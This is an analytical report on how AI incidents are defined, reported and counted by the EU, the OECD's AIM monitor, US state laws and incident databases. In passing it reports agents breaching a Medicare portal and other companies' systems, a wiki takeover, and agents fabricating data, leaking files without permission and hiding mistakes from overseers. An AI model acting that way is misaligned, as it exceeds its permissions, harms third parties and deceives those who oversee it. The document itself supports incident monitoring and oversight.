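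A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report about RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Sources disagree about whether OpenAI reported the wiki case. Euractiv writes that it did not. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quotes the Commission as saying it had received "an incident report" from OpenAI, which Hennis took to mean a report on the wiki. The Commission may have been referring to the earlier report on Hugging Face, which would explain the disagreement.

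Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" fairly narrowly. A narrow reading looks correct for the wiki takeover, at least. Hennis goes through the four parts of the definition and finds that only harm to property is even arguable, and posts on a dormant website fall far short of serious harm. The OECD's categories would still cover the takeover, as a minor AI incident if it caused the wiki's owner any loss, and otherwise perhaps as a hazard.

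Several companies had similar cases in 2026. Fischer and Presta report that an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, and that OpenAI waited a month to tell the government, then did so by writing to a general public inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, after a newspaper asked about it. No US federal law clearly required either company to report.

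### Harm, risk or conduct

American states have started to fill that gap, but they use a different term, "critical safety incident". California's SB 53 defines these incidents mostly by the harm they cause. It covers loss of control over an advanced model, or tampering with or theft of the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), but only if somebody dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", a category for disasters with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage. The one exception is that a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, even if no harm results, provided the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

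Developers in California have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Risk alone, however, doesn't make an event reportable. New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, both take effect at the start of 2027. Fischer and Presta describe the two laws' definition as essentially the same as California's, with a deadline of 72 hours. They think no breakout so far has clearly met that definition.

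An event can easily be an AI incident under the OECD's definition and fall far below the state laws' thresholds. The Hugging Face case is one example. A wrongful refusal of benefits to thousands of families would be another, because the state laws deal with catastrophes and have no general provision for violations of rights. The state laws do cover a model's deception of its own developer before it has harmed anyone, which the EU AI Act's definition leaves out and the OECD would call a hazard.

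OpenAI's framework, announced in September 2026, depends entirely on conduct. It concerns "misalignment", which *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) explains as a divergence between a model's goals or actions and human intentions and values. Wheatley describes the framework as a way for users to report such cases, while Euractiv calls it an internal framework meant to speed up reporting. Alongside it, OpenAI disclosed six cases in which agents had made up data, moved files onto the public internet without permission and hidden their mistakes from the people overseeing them.

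Most of these would probably be AI hazards under the OECD's definitions, and probably none would be serious incidents under the EU AI Act. A definition based on conduct doesn't depend on whether harm happens to follow, but a divergence from "human intentions and values" could include almost any disappointing answer from a chatbot. Under a voluntary framework, OpenAI decides which divergences are worth reporting.

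### Who has borrowed from whom

The OECD's wording resembles the AI Act's because the OECD followed the EU's text, not because the EU adopted the OECD's definition. California, New York and Illinois chose their own term and a much higher threshold.

The EU has shown more interest in the OECD's tools than in its 2024 definitions. *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) says the EU's approach "seeks alignment with international initiatives", and gives AIM and the common reporting framework as examples. It doesn't mention the definitions, although the OECD wrote them as a basis for both projects. The Commission can align its template with the OECD's list of questions, but it can't change the threshold in Article 3(49) through guidance. Shared questions would still help researchers check EU reports against the OECD's definition.

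## How the definitions became a reporting form and a news monitor

The OECD uses its definitions in two projects. The common reporting framework is a form with 29 items for people who want to report an AI incident or hazard. AIM, the OECD's monitor, searches the news every day and automatically labels what it finds, so it doesn't depend on people submitting reports.

### A form with 29 items, seven of them mandatory

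Perset and colleagues published the common reporting framework in February 2025. They listed 88 candidate items from four sources: the AIID, AIM, the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems and its portal on product recalls. They kept the ten items that appeared in at least three of the sources, such as the country and the people affected. They then added 19 that they thought a report needed, such as who is submitting it and how large the harm was. Three of the four sources belong to the OECD, so an item could count as widely used even if only the OECD used it. This is forgivable in a first version, and the OECD encourages national authorities to test the form.

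Only seven items are mandatory. Here they are for an invented report in which a nurse describes the fatal overdose from the hospital dosing tool.

| Mandatory item | The nurse's answer |
|---|---|
| Title | Dosing tool recommends fatal dose of blood thinner |
| Description | The tool read a weight in pounds as kilograms and recommended more than twice the right dose. I gave the injection and the patient died. |
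| How the AI system is related to the incident | Direct cause; overreliance |
| Submitter information | Hospital nurse, user of the system, email address |
| Supporting material | Screenshot of the recommendation |
| Severity | Serious incident; serious hazard |
| Harm type | Physical |

The severity options are the five terms from the 2024 paper, plus "other". Submitters can choose more than one, so the nurse can record both the death and the continuing danger on other wards. The definitions alone gave no rule for such a case. She also has to decide what "serious" means, because the form sets no threshold. That is easy for a death but would be harder for a week of bruising.

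The harm types are tidier than headings (a) to (d) in the definitions. Reputational harm is a separate type, so it would apply to both a bank and its director if the same false story damaged them.

The form's item on how the system relates to the incident partly explains the phrase "directly or indirectly". Under the form, a system is directly involved if it caused the harm, contributed to it or failed to act, as when a fraud detector misses a suspicious payment. Indirect involvement covers overreliance, misuse, human error and failure to comply with the law. None of these categories fits very well if a doctor miscalculates a dose by hand because the hospital dropped its AI tool, but the list isn't meant to be exhaustive, and "other" is an option here too.

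The nurse's report is complete even though it omits the date, the country, the product and the developer, all of which are optional. Another hospital couldn't tell from her report whether it uses the same tool, and a statistician couldn't assign the death to a year. Perset and colleagues kept the mandatory list short to make reporting easier, and they allow authorities to require more. A witness may not know a product's version number, but nearly everyone knows the date and the country, so it is hard to see what the OECD gained by making those two optional.

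The OECD planned to test the form by letting people submit reports to its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). In September 2025 it described this process as "currently being developed". Submissions do not seem to have begun by mid-November 2026, when the OECD still labelled AIM "beta" and described it as a monitor of media discourse.

### How AIM sorts the news

AIM began in 2023. The OECD's *AI Incidents* page calls it a "reality check" on the definitions and "not the final product". In September 2025, the OECD described the method below, which it had used since November 2024.

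AIM gets its news from Event Registry, a platform that groups articles about the same happening into an "event" and tags it with concepts. Each day, AIM collects about 1,000 events with AI-related tags, such as machine learning or self-driving car. GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI, filters out events that seem to involve neither an incident nor a hazard. The larger GPT-4o then sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.

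Up to this point, the models have worked from a summary of each event. They next classify each article separately from its text, and AIM gives the event the most common label. In the OECD's example, the models first label an event an incident but then classify two of its three articles as hazards, so the event becomes a hazard. If none of the articles describes an incident or a hazard, AIM drops the event.

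A third OpenAI model, o3-mini, generates a title, a summary and details such as the country and type of harm. It uses three articles from different outlets, favouring outlets that rank highly in their own countries. Finally, AIM finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini checks whether the new event belongs with any of them. If not, AIM creates a new entry.

The vote among articles should correct some errors caused by a misleading summary. But it gives each article equal weight, regardless of its evidence. If a driverless bus injures a passenger and only the local paper reports the injury, two national stories describing a near miss will outvote the local one.

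AIM, the OECD's news monitor, adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later ones are likely to end up as a separate event. Many AI harms come to light slowly, through lawsuits and investigations, so one harm can easily produce several entries. AIM also generates an entry's details only once, when it adds the entry, so if an injured passenger dies a week later, the entry may still record an injury.

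AIM uses only two of the OECD's five categories, incident and hazard, so readers can't count serious AI incidents or AI disasters by label.

### What ends up under each label

By November 2026, the explanations that AIM generates for its labels also mentioned "Complementary Information", for responses and updates to past incidents, and "Beneficial Use". The OECD has therefore changed the sorting since September 2025 and may have changed the models too.

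Some of AIM's labels are hard to reconcile with the 2024 definitions. In the Greek town of Kastoria, scammers used AI to imitate the voice of an elderly couple's daughter. The mother became suspicious and locked the perpetrator in a room, and the couple lost nothing. AIM labelled this an incident because it involved "harm or attempted harm", but the OECD's definition doesn't include attempts. The couple may have been badly frightened, though, and psychological harm does count, so the label could be right for a different reason. AIM also counted a long outage of Microsoft's services as an AI incident, partly on the grounds that it had affected the company's AI assistant. But Microsoft denied that AI had caused the outage, and the definition requires the AI system to lead to the harm.

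The entries that the OECD's monitor, AIM, labelled as hazards are stranger. One concerns a maker of military robots that failed to pay its staff after its chief executive had borrowed $4.6 million from the company to buy a home. Two others, both from 12 September 2026, seem to describe the same announcement, in which the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI supported slowing down AI development to reduce its dangers.

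*RiskNet* (2026), another dataset built from news, would exclude many of these. To count as an incident in *RiskNet*, an article must identify an actor, a type of incident, an AI system and either a time or a place. Articles about AI risk that don't meet this standard go into a separate class for general discussion. AIM should probably adopt a similar rule for hazards, but the 2024 paper makes this difficult because it also counts risks as hazards.

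### Ten a day or thirty

In the OECD's description of the method, a summary table lists AIM's output as about 10 incidents or hazards a day, but a note below the table gives an average of 30. The OECD doesn't explain the difference.

AIM's own totals match neither the figure of 10 a day nor the figure of 30. The monitor listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026 and about 19,051 two months later, an increase of roughly 23 a day. Perhaps the lower figure dates from a time when AIM found fewer, but the discrepancy remains unresolved.

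### More incidents, but not a larger share of AI news

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, published in February 2026, analyses AIM's data and sorts the media reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. Some themes' share of the coverage grew, some themes' share shrank, and others attracted attention only intermittently. A shrinking share doesn't imply fewer cases. If total coverage doubles while a theme's share falls from 10% to 8%, coverage of that theme still grows by 60%.

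The total number of AI incidents has grown, and the OECD's overview page describes an "exponential increase", but AI news has grown too. In a conference talk in January 2026, the OECD (2026) reported that incidents had remained stable relative to all the AI-related events it detected. AIM's front page even says they have "gone down as a share of all AI news". A change of method also complicates comparisons over several years, because AIM used older machine-learning techniques until November 2024. The OECD was still relabelling the earlier entries in September 2025.

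Neither the total nor the share measures how often AI causes harm. The total rises if journalists become more interested in AI failures, or if more people use AI, even when each use is as safe as before. The share divides incidents by all news about AI, much of which concerns investments, product launches and politics. More news about AI company finances would therefore lower the share even if AI systems were no safer.

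Reported crashes involving self-driving cars nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, but the crash rate fell because the cars drove much further. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* counts 537 crashes that companies reported to the US road-safety regulator in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. It estimates that the distance driven rose from about 57 million miles to 187 million, which reduced the rate from about 9.4 crashes per million miles to 5.4. The 2025 mileage is partly extrapolated, but it would have to be far too high to reverse the result.

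For most AI systems, nobody publishes a measure of use comparable to mileage for cars. The news also covers some harms much better than others. A US chatbot that gives a shocking answer will probably make headlines, while a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may never make them, even if it harms far more people.

### Seventy-seven entries and three cases

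The same researchers searched AIM for US cases from 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries. After they removed duplicates and articles about general patterns, three individual cases remained.

AIM can also undercount. The OECD's *AI-Generated Disinformation Becomes Routine, Undermining Public Trust* (2026) is a single entry about a sharp rise in fake content across European news, which presumably involved many separate fakes. Very few harmful conversations with chatbots are reported in the press. Using OpenAI's published figures, the researchers estimated that chatbots responded badly to somebody at risk of self-harm in about 4 million US conversations in 2025, up from 2.4 million in 2024. The estimate assumes that other companies' chatbots resemble OpenAI's, but even a tenth of it would be far more than either 77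 or three.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, cleaned up AIM's records on a larger scale. They combined these records with the AIID and the AIAAIC Repository, used language models to discard AIM records without actual harm, and grouped reports of the same event. This left 9,001 incidents since 2016. Of these, 6,129 came from AIM, which listed more than 17,000 incidents and hazards at the time. The gap between AIM's two figures includes genuine hazards and incidents that the other two databases already had, so it isn't an error rate. But quoting AIM's headline total as a number of AI harms greatly overstates how many it contains.

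### Human editors and graded harm

Volunteers submit articles to the AIID, and editors decide whether each one describes a new incident, belongs to an existing one or should be left out. In 2026, when AIM held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, the AIID held 1,460 incidents. AIM searches far more news and has more duplicates and trend stories. A narrower definition can't explain the AIID's smaller total, because the AIID also counts near harms as incidents.

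Human editing has its own bias. Of the 5,866 submissions the AIID had received, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, so the database depends heavily on what a small group of people happens to read.

Editors also let in some general stories. The search for self-harm cases found 12 AIID entries for 2025: six individual cases, three safety tests and three composite accounts. The researchers estimated that these entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations, nearly all of them from two of the composites. A single entry can therefore cover one death or tens of thousands of conversations. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), which reviews more than 750 of the database's incidents, concludes that some uncertainty about causes, severity and the extent of harm is unavoidable.

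MIT's AI Incident Tracker tries to address this unevenness by grading the AIID's cases. According to MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, a language model reads the reports on each incident and rates 13 types of harm, such as physical injury, financial loss and psychological harm, on a five-level scale from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic". This is more informative than the OECD's labels because it grades each type of harm separately. A data leak that cost its victims a lot of money but injured nobody gets a high grade for financial loss and a low one for physical injury, whereas the OECD would give the whole event a single label.

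The scale's bottom level, "Negligible", is awkward because it includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. The scale also rates incidents one at a time, so it misses harms that build up over many events, such as job losses. The tracker's data separate direct from indirect harm, whereas the OECD's definition treats them alike. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses a version with 1,498 incidents, each rated separately for direct, indirect and inferred harm. The largest group, with 567 incidents, involved malicious actors. That fits TIME's report that cases of malicious use had grown faster than any other kind, rising eightfold since 2022. These figures come from news and voluntary submissions, so they have the same weakness as AIM's totals.

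### Do people and models agree on the labels?

MIT says its model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. MIT hasn't yet published the study behind this claim, and warns that some misclassifications probably remain.

Two other projects measured agreement using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. Allmendinger and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 label every incident and compared its answers with a human coder's on 100 of them, which gave a kappa of 0.92. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, independently labelled a tenth of the incidents. The two models agreed more on the type of risk (0.88 to 0.90) than on who had deployed the system (0.66 to 0.84). These are good results, but they come from a detailed codebook with rules for close calls, and they cover labels such as the type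 of risk, not the choice between incident and hazard.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* reports a smaller test with an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Three people and the model judged whether incidents involved a self-driving car that had caused injury or damage, and four people and the model did the same for chatbots and self-harm. On the overall decision, the average kappa between people was only 0.56 for cars and 0.68 for chatbots. Agreement between the model and the people was slightly higher, at 0.69 and 0.81. With so few raters, the researchers treat this as a sanity check, not as proof that the model is as good as a person.

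The breakdown is more useful for judging the OECD's definitions. People agreed fairly well on whether the harmful event had happened, with a kappa of 0.80 for cars and 0.87 for chatbots. They agreed less on whether the case involved the right kind of system or user. The model did about as well as people on harmful events involving chatbots, but its agreement with them on cars was only 0.51. Opus 5.5's results suggest that a stronger model would probably do better.

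Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of the distinction between AI incidents and AI hazards, and the OECD's description of AIM gives no error rate. People would probably agree less about hazards, since these raters only judged what had already happened.
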